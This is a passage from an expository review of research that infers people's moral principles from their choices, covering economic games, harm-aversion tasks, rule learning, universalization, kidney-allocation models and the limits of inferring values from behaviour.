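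Self-interest makes it difficult to tell which ideal someone holds. If Ida keeps 667 kroner, she may be a liberal egalitarian acting fairly or a strict egalitarian taking 167 more than she thinks fair. Cappelen and colleagues assumed that people weigh income against the square of the difference between what they keep and their fair share. Each person then keeps their fair share plus a fixed fraction of the total, and the fraction is larger for people who care less about fairness. A second game against a partner with the same investment and multiplier can reveal Ida's ideal, because half is the fair share under all three ideals. She would keep 50% if she were the liberal egalitarian and 67% if she were the strict egalitarian.

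The researchers estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. The standard errors of the first two figures are about nine percentage points, which is too large to tell which of those two groups is bigger. But leaving out any one of the ideals made the model fit clearly worse. The researchers did not try to classify individual students, because 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the three ideals required.

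This method improves on the plain dictator game, in which a selfish person with one fairness ideal can make the same choice as a generous person with another. Its estimates depend on the assumed formula, though the share of people holding each ideal changed by only a few percentage points when Cappelen and colleagues tried alternatives.

### If everyone acted alike

All the principles so far concern who ends up with how much. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held instead that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) looked for a version of this idea in choices about money. Its utility function has weights for earning more or less than the other player, and another for the payoff the person would get if the other player used the same strategy.

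The two kinds of concern can lead to different choices, as an invented trust game shows. If the first player does not invest, both players get 55 points. If the first player invests, the second can either share, so that both get 60, or keep 90 and leave the first player 10. Each player is equally likely to have either role and has to plan for both. Suppose Tom believes that only 30% of second players share. If he invests as first player, he can expect 25 points for himself and 81 for the other player. If he cares only about his own points, he will not invest, because 25 is less than 55. He will also not invest if he cares equally about both players, because their expected total would fall from 110 to 106. If he dislikes inequality, he has a further reason not to invest.

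A fully Kantian Tom ignores what he expects others to do and compares plans as if both players followed them. Never investing gives him 55 points. Investing and keeping gives him an average of 50, because he is equally likely to get 90 or 10. Investing and sharing gives him 60, so he invests.

Tom's decision to invest is informative only if the researcher knows that he expects most people not to share. So when Van Leeuwen and Alger had 136 participants choose in both roles in 18 games, they also asked them what they expected others to do. Most participants' choices were compatible with some Kantian concern. When the researchers sorted participants into two or three types, every type combined this concern with a dislike of earning less than the other player, earning more, or both. Including Kantian concern made the model fit substantially better, and adding terms for rewarding kindness and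 punishing unkindness hardly changed its estimated weight.

The finding concerns a narrow version of Kant's principle, in which people ask how much money they themselves would make if everyone acted as they do. It is also inferred from choices, and a participant's choices could fit the formula even if the participant never thought about everyone doing the same. Psychologists can ask people about this directly.

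### Money against electric shocks

Dictator games are mostly about benefits. To study harm, the psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues in 2014 had people choose between options that paired different amounts of money with different numbers of painful electric shocks. The decider always got the money, but the shocks went to the decider in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes the task and the model of people's choices.

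Later studies with the same task show how researchers make the choice feel real. In *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame*, participants arrived in pairs and were randomly assigned to be the decider or the receiver. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, the researchers first matched the strength of the shocks to each person's pain scale. They promised to carry out one randomly chosen decision and to keep all decisions anonymous. The stranger in that study was a confederate, so the stakes were real partly because participants believed in them.

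The model gives the more harmful option the value

*V* = (1 − *h*) × extra money − *h* × extra shocks

and again uses the softmax rule. Here *h* is the person's aversion to harm, with separate values for shocks to themselves and to the stranger. The two options are equally attractive when each extra shock brings in *h*/(1 − *h*) units of money, so this ratio is the person's price for a shock. Suppose, with invented numbers and money in pounds, that *h* is 1/5 for a woman's own shocks and 1/3 for the stranger's. She would then demand 25 pence for each extra shock to herself and 50 pence for each one to the stranger.

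The actual difference went in the same direction. On average, people demanded more money to increase a stranger's shocks than their own, and would pay more to prevent a stranger's shocks than their own. Yu and colleagues call this behaviour "hyperaltruistic", because standard theories assume that people care about others no more than about themselves.

In dictator games, by contrast, people typically keep more than three quarters of the money. People thus seem to give a stranger's gain less weight than their own but a stranger's pain more, at least when they would profit from causing the pain. No single weight on other people's welfare can fit both results, so a weight estimated from one kind of experiment may be badly wrong for the other.

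People might also demand a high price for a stranger's pain either because it seems worse than their own or because money earned by hurting someone else is worth less to them. The ratio *h*/(1 − *h*) would be the same either way. Yu and colleagues report brain scans that support the second explanation. The more hyperaltruistic people were, the less a region involved in valuing rewards responded to money made from a stranger's shocks compared with money made from their own. The researchers found no region where the difference between responses to a stranger's pain and to one's own correlated with hyperaltruism. This evidence is only correlational, but it suggests a principle like "don't profit from hurting people" rather than "a stranger's pain matters more than mine".

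### What real stakes add and leave out

People may be less tempted by an imaginary reward than by a real one, so hypothetical choices could make them look more principled than they are. This was the premise of *What we say and what we do*, which compared real and imagined choices between personal gain and another person's pain. But hypothetical choices can sometimes show the direction of a preference. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* used an online version of the shock task in which both the shocks and the money were imaginary. Participants chose the less harmful option more often when the shocks were for someone else (46% of the time) than when they were for themselves (37%).

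Real stakes also bring in self-interest, which Rawls wanted to keep out. Choices in these games therefore reflect both what people think is right and how much money they are willing to give up for it. Cappelen and colleagues' model is meant to separate the two, which the plain dictator game cannot do. Experimenters cannot attach real stakes to the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem.

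Critics also object that these games measure something other than moral principles. A student who receives money and a form for passing some of it on may conclude that the experimenter expects sharing, or may share in order to feel like a decent person. Some evidence supports the critics. Andreoni and Miller cite two double-blind experiments, in which even the experimenter could not know who gave what. Dictators in those experiments gave 9% and 15% on average, compared with 23% in Andreoni and Miller's own study. Choices also depend on which options are available. Bruhin and colleagues cite a bargaining game in which 71% of proposers preferred a 10–10 split to keeping 17 and offering 3. When the equal split was replaced with 9 for the proposer and 11 for the other player, only 33% chose the fairer option, although it cost them just one unit more than the equal split had.

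Fairness shrinks under these conditions but does not disappear. Cappelen and colleagues paid students through a system that prevented anyone from linking names to earnings, and students still offered 27% on average. The researchers also tested whether students picked whichever fairness ideal suited them. Doing so would have justified keeping an average of 59% instead of 50% in games where the ideals could disagree. Students kept 73% in those games and 71% in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

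Consistent choices do not show that a person would act the same way elsewhere, because someone who merely follows a norm of equal sharing in the laboratory would fully satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Anonymity also does little to remove concerns about self-image, since people still know what they did. But a person who gives in order to feel fair must already have some idea of what fairness requires, and their choices can reveal that idea even if the wish to feel good makes them give more. The games are therefore better evidence of which standards of fairness people recognise than of how much money they would give up to uphold them elsewhere.

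## Learning rules and their exceptions

People more often state a moral principle as a rule with an exception, such as "wait your turn, unless you only need a new spoon", than as a list of weights. Several research groups have built methods that express principles as rules with exceptions. These methods have to determine how broadly a rule applies and when people will accept an exception.

### How wide is the rule?

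Suppose a child is learning a rule from examples of people breaking it. A narrow rule would forbid 5 kinds of act, and a wide rule would forbid those 5 and 15 others. The child sees three violations, all of which fall under the narrow rule. Both rules fit, but if the wide rule were the right one, it would be a coincidence that all three violations were among the narrow rule's 5 kinds. If each violation is equally likely to be any kind of act the rule forbids, the probability of these three is (1/20)³ under the wide rule and (1/5)³ under the narrow one. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1.

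Under the size principle, among rules that fit the examples, those that cover fewer cases get more support, and the difference grows with each example. Bayes' theorem combines this evidence with what the learner believed before. If the examples favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1, a child who initially thought the wide rule four times as likely would end up favouring the narrow one by 16 to 1. The same reasoning applies to words. Someone who hears a new word used for three Dalmatians should suspect it means "Dalmatian" and not "dog".

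In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues used the size principle to explain why people distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. A rule against causing an outcome is narrower than a rule against causing or allowing it. If all the violations a child hears about are actions, the child has good reason to infer the narrower rule. Ordinary learning could then produce the action principle found in the paired scenarios, without the innate moral grammar that Mikhail and others propose.

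In the experiments, participants saw examples of violations and then judged new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, people who had seen someone cause a bad outcome extended the rule to other acts and outcomes, but not to someone who had failed to prevent the outcome.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, point out that a single example was enough to produce this result. One example gives odds of only 4 to 1 in the invented case above, so participants probably already expected rules to be about actions. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire this expectation from the rules they have already learned, most of which are about actions, though it might instead be innate. In support of their suggestion, they found that people who had just learned several rules against allowing an outcome were more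 likely to interpret a new rule in the same way.

The 64 to 1 ratio assumes that the examples are a random sample of everything the rule forbids. If parents scold children for hitting but seldom notice when a child fails to stop a fight, the child would hear only about actions under either rule, and the examples would favour neither rule. The size principle can therefore explain how a sensible learner comes to distinguish doing from allowing, but that learner could still be wrong about the rule.

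### When there is no rule yet

People also judge cases for which nobody has taught them a rule. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) uses a story about twenty people on holiday who fish in the same lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, it does no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows nobody else will.

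This is a threshold problem, in which an action harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do. A natural objection to John is "What if everybody did that?" Levine and colleagues call this way of judging universalization. They take the question to mean what would happen if everybody *felt free* to do the same. Under a literal reading, many harmless actions would be wrong, including becoming a dentist, since society would collapse if everybody became one. Everybody is free to become a dentist, and this does no harm because few people want to.

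The model needs to know how many people would use the hook if they felt free to. Call this number *n*, and let *U*(*n*) be how well things would go if *n* people used it. Then

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(*τ* × [*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)] + *β*))

Here *τ* determines how much the consequences matter, and *β* how far people lean towards yes or no when the consequences are equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *τ* is 1, *β* is −1, and the outcome is worth 0 if nobody uses the hook, +0.5 if three people do and −3 if ten do. The model then gives an 82% chance that a participant will accept John's plan when three people are interested in using the hook, and a 12% chance when ten are, although John would be the only user in both cases.

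Levine and colleagues compared this model with four rivals:

| Model | What the verdict depends on | As more people want the hook, acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Universalization | what would happen if everyone interested felt free to use it | drops at the threshold and stays low |
| Outcome | what one more hook would do | stays the same |
| Pessimistic outcome | what one more hook would do if everyone interested ends up using it | drops at the threshold, then recovers |
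| Rule | whether a rule forbids it | stays the same |
| Norm | how many people seem to think it wrong | may fall, but not because of the threshold |

In the first test, about 600 people judged John's plan or a similar one involving mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams. When none of the others wanted the hook, 76% found the plan acceptable. When all of them wanted it but had decided against it for the sake of the fish, 44% did. The norm model could still explain this, since nineteen people holding back resembles a norm. In the next test, everyone else therefore refused the hook because they were committed to traditional fishing. John's plan was acceptable to 51% of people when too many hooks would destroy the fish, and to 93% when any number would be harmless.

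A further experiment makes it less likely that people simply object to free-riding. When John is fishing, his extra fish depend on other people's restraint whenever there is a threshold. In the new experiment, he runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. He doesn't need the fish, so he gains nothing from the others' restraint, yet acceptance still fell from 71% when nobody else wanted the oil to 42% when everybody did. This result suggests a broader concern than the Kantian one that van Leeuwen and Alger found in money games, where people considered what they would earn if everyone acted alike. Here they took account of harm to the fishermen even though John would escape it.

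Most participants, however, did not universalize. Levine and colleagues showed 350 people six versions of the fishing story, with between 0 and 19 others interested in the hook. Of the participants, 55% always found John's plan acceptable, 18% never did, and only the remaining 27% changed their answers with the number of interested people. Universalization accounted well for this minority's judgments. Their acceptance fell mainly at the threshold, whether the harm began after four users or after ten, and the same values of *τ* and *β* fitted both cases. The fit improved when the researchers replaced their own idealised *U* with other participants' ratings of how things would turn out.

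Kohlberg had argued that people universalize only after studying moral theory. To test this, Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. In one version, the other children want rocks too but leave them to keep the path intact. In the other, only Jimmy wants one. Of the 180 children who judged two such stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 objected only when others were interested, and 11 did the reverse. The difference between the last two groups is unlikely to be due to chance and did not depend on age, but it comes from only 37 children. The children also never judged a version without a threshold, so the experiment cannot rule out the norm model for them.

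### When people may cut in line

Everyone knows the rule about waiting in line and its exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) wrote 25 short stories about people who want to skip a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. In one, a customer has dropped his soup spoon and wants to ask the cashier for another. The 301 participants who passed attention checks each judged the stories for one location. They also rated how much better or worse off cutting would make the cutter, various people in the line, and everyone in the line combined. Finally, they said how things would go if everyone *in this situation* cut in line.

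The rule that people can skip a line when they don't want the main thing it is for explains only some judgments about the deli. It lets the man with the spoon through and stops someone who wants a sandwich. But it would also stop a diabetic who urgently needed sugar, who was the most acceptable cutter, and let through a customer with questions about next week's catering order, who ranked near the bottom.

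The verdicts correlated most strongly with the rating about everyone in the same situation. Harm to other people also mattered, but the rated benefit to the cutter had no effect. That is odd, because the diabetic's need is surely the reason for letting him through. Perhaps participants took his need into account when they imagined a deli that served all such customers first. They also judged cutting at the airport differently from cutting at the deli or the bathroom, even though the ratings of harm to people in the line were similar.

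Awad and colleagues represent these findings as a network. The location and the reason for cutting in line influence people's evaluations, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be, and those evaluations influence the verdict. An arrow also runs directly from location to verdict, which they interpret as a quick response that involves no weighing of consequences. In the 2022 paper, they test which parts of the network are connected but do not report how well it predicts verdicts on new stories.

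They also argue that participants cannot have been following a simple rule, because the share who approved varied gradually from story to story. But approval would also vary gradually if each participant followed a simple rule and the rules differed between participants. Some might think the deli line is for buying food, while others think it is for anything that takes up the cashier's time. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to fit rules to each participant separately.

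### The farmer and the stranger

Awad and colleagues chose which conditions to ask about, whereas Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, used a language model to choose them, as part of a system called COMETH. They collected judgments from 101 people, mostly French and Spanish, on 300 scenarios about six kinds of action, such as stealing, euthanasia and killing to protect. Each person read 50 scenarios and chose blame, neutral or support for each, so each scenario received about 17 judgments.

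One scenario reads, "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." Of the people who judged it, 58.8% supported the farmer, 23.5% were neutral and 17.6% blamed him, which would be ten, four and three people out of 17. COMETH processes the scenario in four steps:

1. A language model reduces the sentence to its core action, shooting a stranger, and the system groups it with scenarios about similar actions.
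2. Within that group, the system clusters scenarios that divided people in similar ways.
3. The language model compares the clusters, lists descriptive features typical of each, and marks which features each scenario has.
4. The system learns a weight for each feature, so that it can assign a new scenario to a cluster without knowing how people judged it. It then predicts that cluster's most common verdict.

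The second step uses a measure of how far one distribution is from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the share of people who gave each answer to the new scenario, and *q* is the corresponding share for the cluster. The farmer's cluster has 58.7% support, 33.2% neutral and 8.1% blame, which gives a *D* of about 0.06. A scenario joins the closest cluster if *D* is below 0.12 and otherwise starts a new one. The system also merges clusters that become too similar.

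In the last step, the farmer's features give a score of 1.02 for the correct cluster and 0.74 for the closest rival. The softmax rule converts these scores into probabilities of 38% and 28%, so COMETH correctly but narrowly predicts support. The features include "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker", but the farmer is the only person in the scenario with a weapon. Some participants may have imagined an armed stranger too, which might be why they supported the farmer. Still, anyone who read the features as an explanation would think the scenario mentioned an armed attacker.

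Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the most common human verdict about 60% of the time on average, compared with about 30% when they asked the same language models directly. One of the three models, Llama 8B, often failed to answer in the required format, and the 30% figure seems to include these failures as wrong answers. Qwen 80B, the largest model, always used the required format, so its results are a fairer comparison. The table averages its results over the prompts.

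| Action | Qwen 80B asked directly | Qwen 80B with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| **Average** | **45%** | **59%** |

With this model, COMETH improved the average by 14 points, but it did worse than direct questioning on three of the six actions. For lies, it was about as accurate as guessing at random among the three answers. All three models were fairly small, so the results don't show how COMETH would compare with the strongest language models.

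Even the 59% may be too high. Morlat and colleagues held out scenarios when they learned the weights, but the language model appears to have been given all the scenarios, sorted into clusters, when it proposed the features. Some of its features for stealing, such as "firewood from neighbor" and "snacks from cafeteria", look like descriptions of single scenarios. Such features can help the system recognise a scenario it has already sorted without helping it judge a new one.

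### Shortcuts in kidney choices

COMETH looks for conditions that explain a group's judgments, while *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) looks for the rules of one person at a time. In earlier interviews about who should get a donated kidney, people described various shortcuts. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A weighted sum cannot represent this shortcut, because it gives the second dependent as much weight as the first.

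Their model has two stages. In the editing stage, it converts each feature of a patient into points, using a function *h* that it learns from the person's choices. In the comparison stage, it adds up the differences in points and converts the total into a probability:

P(choose A) = *σ*(Σ [*h*ᵢ(Aᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(Bᵢ)])

Here Aᵢ is patient A's value on feature *i*, such as two dependents, and *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the softmax rule. For someone who cares only whether there are any dependents, *h* would give 0 points for none and 1 point for one or more. The model can also edit one feature differently depending on another. If every *h* is a straight line and no feature affects how another is edited, the model is an ordinary weighted sum.

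Cousins and colleagues also derive the model's basic form from a few conditions on how people choose. Swapping the patients' positions must not affect the choice, and the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C must determine the probability of choosing A over C. Changes to two different features must combine in a predictable way, except where one feature sets the conditions for the others. A further technical condition is that every probability between 0 and 1 can occur. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real people sometimes violate such conditions, so the model may describe an idealised version of how a person chooses.

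They tested the model on two sets of real participants, who averaged over 300 usable choices each, and on five simulated choosers with known rules. The table shows average accuracy on held-out choices. Logistic regression is a weighted-sum model, and a decision tree predicts each choice through a series of yes-or-no questions.

| | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated choosers |
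|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices clearly better than the decision trees but practically no better than logistic regression. It adds a different description of the person. In its description of one participant, P4, having any dependents mattered much more than having a second one, and extra decades of life counted only for patients without dependents. It predicted 78% of P4's choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression, which captured neither pattern. The decision tree captured both but predicted only 70%.

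The simulations tested whether the method could find rules the researchers already knew. One artificial chooser gave a point for the larger gain in years of life, a point for having any dependents and a point for waiting more than six years, with some random noise added. The fitted model recovered the thresholds for dependents and waiting time. The method beat its competitors for every chooser except one who counted how many features favoured each patient, probably because the formula cannot express that rule exactly. Under the formula, if two decades of extra life beat one by a point, and three beat two by a point, then three must beat one by two points. Someone who only counts features would give one point in all three comparisons.

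The method can therefore recover several kinds of shortcut from choices that follow them. This makes its description of P4 plausible, but its two-point advantage over logistic regression is too small to confirm that description, especially since people don't always answer the same kidney question the same way twice.

### Learning from cases ethicists agree on

All these methods start from ordinary people's judgments, including those on which people disagree. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that learns only from cases on which ethicists agree. They argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

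GenEth's main example is whether a car should take control from its driver. For each case, an ethicist says which action is better and scores both actions on duties such as staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy and preventing harm. GenEth starts with a principle so general that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the minimum scores an action needs until the principle gives the right answer in every case, adding an alternative clause whenever a single set of minimums is not enough.

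| Case added | Agreed verdict | The principle now prefers an action if it is |
|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave the driver in control | at most 1 point worse on autonomy |
| The driver weaves between lanes with nothing ahead | take control | better at staying in lane, *or* at most 1 point worse on both lane and autonomy |
| The driver is speeding to a hospital | leave the driver in control | (no change) |
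| The driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | take control | better at staying in lane, *or* better at preventing a collision, *or* at most 1 point worse on lane and autonomy and at most 3 points worse on preventing harm |

The program can trace each clause back to the cases that required it, so its decisions are easy to explain. But a principle learned from four cases can give a badly wrong answer in a new case. In another case on Anderson and Anderson's list, a driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake. The ethicists judged that the car should take control. By their scores, leaving the driver in control is 2 points better on autonomy and 2 points worse on preventing harm, with no difference on the other duties. The last clause in the table allows an action to be up to 3 points worse on harm, so the four-case principle would leave the driver in control.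 If this case were added to the training set, GenEth would have to correct the clause.

With more cases, the method can do much better. Anderson and Anderson tested principles from several domains by asking ethicists the same questions as the system, and the ethicists agreed with it on 123 of 140 answers. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth prompts for a new feature or a finer scale to distinguish them. This is reasonable when the cases really differ, but ethicists could make almost any set of verdicts consistent by adding enough distinctions.

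### Whether a rule with many exceptions is still general

A rule with enough exceptions could become a separate principle for every case, which Rawls wanted to avoid. But the number of exceptions is a poor measure of generality, because one idea may explain all of them. Someone might accept a dozen reasons for cutting in line because, for each one, it would be fine if everybody with that reason cut. That person has a general principle, which they could also apply to a thirteenth reason.

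A more useful test is whether the conditions give the correct answer in new cases. P4's rule about dependents has a condition but still applies to hundreds of choices, while "Snacks from cafeteria" may apply to only one.

Bayesian rule learning can help decide when an exception is worth adding. There are far more rules with exceptions than without, so a learner should start by treating any particular one as less likely. Suppose an exception makes a rule ten times less likely at the start but halves the number of acts it forbids. Each observed violation that the narrower rule also forbids then doubles the odds in its favour. Three such violations multiply the odds by only 8, too little to offset the tenfold difference, but a fourth raises the factor to 16. Under this approach, an exception that explains a single case will seldom be worth adding.

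Exceptions are a bigger problem for universalization. John could propose that everybody named John may use the new hook on 17 July, and the lake would survive if everyone followed that rule. Anyone can justify an exception for themselves by describing their situation narrowly enough. Levine and colleagues raise this problem and leave it open. Their participants presumably ignored John's name because they assumed that names are morally irrelevant, but the model does not explain how they knew which details to ignore.

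The exceptions people accept can also change with experience. *Learning From Outcomes Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning* reports four experiments with 2,328 participants, who faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the outcome of each choice and gradually shifted towards whichever approach had produced better results. Many seemed to have learned about the approaches in general, because the shift carried over to decisions about donating real money. A list of exceptions extracted from someone's choices may therefore need revising once that person has seen the results of following the rule.

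## Why a model that predicts choices may miss the principle behind them

In the kidney experiments, a weighted sum and a model of mental shortcuts predicted people's choices about equally well but described different ways of choosing. Psychologists who studied clinical judgment had encountered this problem by 1960. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) discusses a counselling psychologist, D, who rated how sociable people were from their scores on eight personality scales. In an interview, D described a method full of patterns and exceptions. For example, D reported paying little attention to scores near the average and reading some scales in pairs that mattered only if both scores were high or both low.

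Hoffman turned this description into a formula, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings (1 would be a perfect match). A plain weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the formula may not have captured what D meant. Still, the formula based on D's description predicted the ratings no better than the weighted sum did.

Hoffman suspected that people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, so D may have been wrong about judging by patterns. Or D may have judged by patterns, and the weighted sum reproduced the results anyway. Weighted sums are good at this because a high score on a given scale usually pushes the judgment in the same direction, whatever the other scores are. Hoffman called such a formula "paramorphic", a word from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal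 structures, so a chemist who knows only the formula can't tell which mineral it is.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that weighted sums predicted real outcomes better than human judges did, even when the weights were random. Predicting an outcome is a different task from imitating a judge, but if random weights can do well, good predictions are weak evidence that a particular set of weights is the right one.

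Two rules that agree on every familiar case can disagree on a new one, so predicting D's ratings accurately is not enough to identify D's principle. Accurate prediction is enough for a clinic that wants a computer to take over D's ratings, and Hoffman thought it was enough for scientific purposes too.

### A strict priority rule that looks like a weighted sum

Two people can follow different principles and still make all the same choices, as in this invented example. Omar gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents, and considers how many decades of life each patient would gain only to break a tie. Rosa gives each patient 3 points per dependent and 1 point per decade gained, then gives the kidney to the patient with the higher total.

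| Pair | Patient A | Patient B | Omar picks | Rosa's points (A to B) | Rosa picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 dependents, 0 decades | 1 dependent, 2 decades | A | 6 to 5 | A |
| 2 | 0 dependents, 2 decades | 1 dependent, 0 decades | B | 2 to 3 | B |
| 3 | 1 dependent, 1 decade | 1 dependent, 2 decades | B | 4 to 5 | B |
| 4 | 2 dependents, 1 decade | 0 dependents, 2 decades | A | 7 to 2 | A |
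| 5 | 1 dependent, 0 decades | 0 dependents, 4 decades | A | 3 to 4 | B |

Omar and Rosa will never disagree as long as patients have at most two dependents and gain at most two decades, because one extra dependent is worth 3 points to Rosa and a difference in decades can make up at most 2.

The same trick works with more features. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) described patients by four features with three levels each, which allows 6,561 comparisons. A weighted sum with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 per level would make the same choice as a strict priority rule in every comparison. If people applied either rule without error, adding participants or sessions could not show which one they used.

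The obvious remedy is to test a scenario outside the usual range, such as the fifth pair. If someone picks A there, Rosa's weights are wrong. But a person who gives 10 points per dependent would also pick A, so the answer only sets a minimum on how much a dependent counts relative to a decade. An experimenter can keep raising the number of decades, but once it exceeds a human lifetime, they can't use any realistic pair to distinguish a strict priority from a very large weight. The difference then no longer matters for handing out kidneys, but it still matters for the principle, since Omar thinks that no amount of extra life could outweigh a dependent and Rosa thinks that enough of it could.

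Asking Rosa and Omar the same questions repeatedly can reveal a difference that single answers don't show, because their mistakes may follow different patterns. Suppose Rosa's choices follow the softmax rule. When A has one more dependent and the decades are equal, A leads by 3 points and she picks A 95% of the time. When A also has two fewer decades, as in the first pair, the lead shrinks to 1 point and she picks A only 73% of the time. Omar doesn't look at the decades in either case, so they should not affect how often he slips.

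*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 289 people with those of several language models on all 28 pairings of eight patients. Two DeepSeek models seemed to put age strictly first, preferring the younger patient regardless of drinking and health. People seemed to compromise. They also tended to put age before drinking, but could favour an older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had had skin cancer. However, this result describes the group, and if some people put age strictly first while others put drinking or health strictly first, their combined choices would look like a compromise even if nobody had compromised.

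Researchers can use interviews to find rules worth testing, as they did for the kidney model with shortcuts. D's description was also specific enough to test. An experimenter could have shown D a profile with an extreme score on one scale of a pair and an average score on the other. The extreme score should hardly matter under D's stated method, but should count in full under a weighted sum. I think testing a person's account is a better use of an interview than accepting it as the answer.

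A computer can also choose each new scenario based on earlier answers, which researchers call active learning. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that its success depends on the assumed model and on how variable people's answers are. This is a problem when the model itself is in doubt, because a program based on a weighted sum will select pairs that help estimate the weights and may never present one that would reveal a strict priority.

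### A reward and its negative

Even with perfect scenarios, a researcher must assume something about how people's values lead to their choices. The choice models in the previous sections assume that people usually pick the option they value more. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that choices alone cannot support this assumption. The paper is about computers that try to infer people's goals from their behaviour, but the argument applies to anyone who does the same.

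They split a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, states how good each action is in each situation by that person's own values. The planner, *p*, turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both parts. Many combinations fit any behaviour whatsoever:

- The person is perfectly rational, and whatever they did was what they most wanted to do.
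- The person values nothing, and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants the opposite of what they seem to want, and always picks the worst option by their own standards.

Further observation cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

The third combination is easiest to see in the softmax rule. Add a number *k* for how reliably people act on their values, which the earlier formulas left at 1:

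P(save A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (*v*A − *v*B)))

Suppose someone saves a child instead of a dog 90% of the time. The formula gives 90% if the child is worth 2.2, the dog is worth 0 and *k* is 1. It also gives 90% if the child is worth −2.2 and *k* is −1, because the minus signs cancel. In the second version, the person would prefer to save the dog but usually saves the child by mistake.

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not rule out the reversed story, which is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a combination, and the reversed story adds only two minus signs to that program. The perfectly rational person and the person who values nothing are among the simplest combinations.

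The true account is probably more complex than either, because it must describe human biases in detail. For instance, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and mistakes would have to include the size of the effect for each product. A researcher who chooses the simplest explanation could therefore choose a wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann give several arguments for this last step, but it remains a conjecture. They prove the result about minus signs for any programming language in which flipping a sign takes little code.

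Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity, which the two call "normative assumptions". One is that people mostly act on their values, which is enough to rule out the explanation that the person secretly prefers the dog.

The penalty for swerving in the Moral Machine models could reflect the moral view that causing a death is worse than allowing one. It could also reflect only a reluctance to depart from the default, which people might disown if someone pointed it out. The estimated penalty would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

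### What response times can add

Measuring how long people take to answer can help researchers separate the values behind a choice from a bias toward one answer. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* models a decision as a random walk between two lines, one for acting and one for doing nothing. Each small, irregular step reflects the person's impressions of how valuable the two options are, and the person answers when the walk reaches a line. The values determine which way the steps tend to go. A decision bias moves the starting point closer to one line, which makes that answer quicker and more frequent, especially among fast responses.

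To separate values from bias, the researchers took the values from different people doing a different task. American students had rated 23 kinds of people, from a terrorist to an orphan, on a scale where a chimpanzee was worth 1,000 points. The researchers used these ratings to predict the answers of British and Chinese students in dilemmas where they could save someone from dying by causing another death.

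The model fitted all three samples well with the American ratings as input. A sample of 32 British students needed a starting point shifted 10% of the way towards doing nothing, and a sample of 58 needed no shift. The 39 Chinese students needed a shift of 57%, which raised the share of variation in the Chinese averages that the model accounted for from 32% to 93%. The researchers conclude that the three countries share a set of values and that culture mainly changes the bias.

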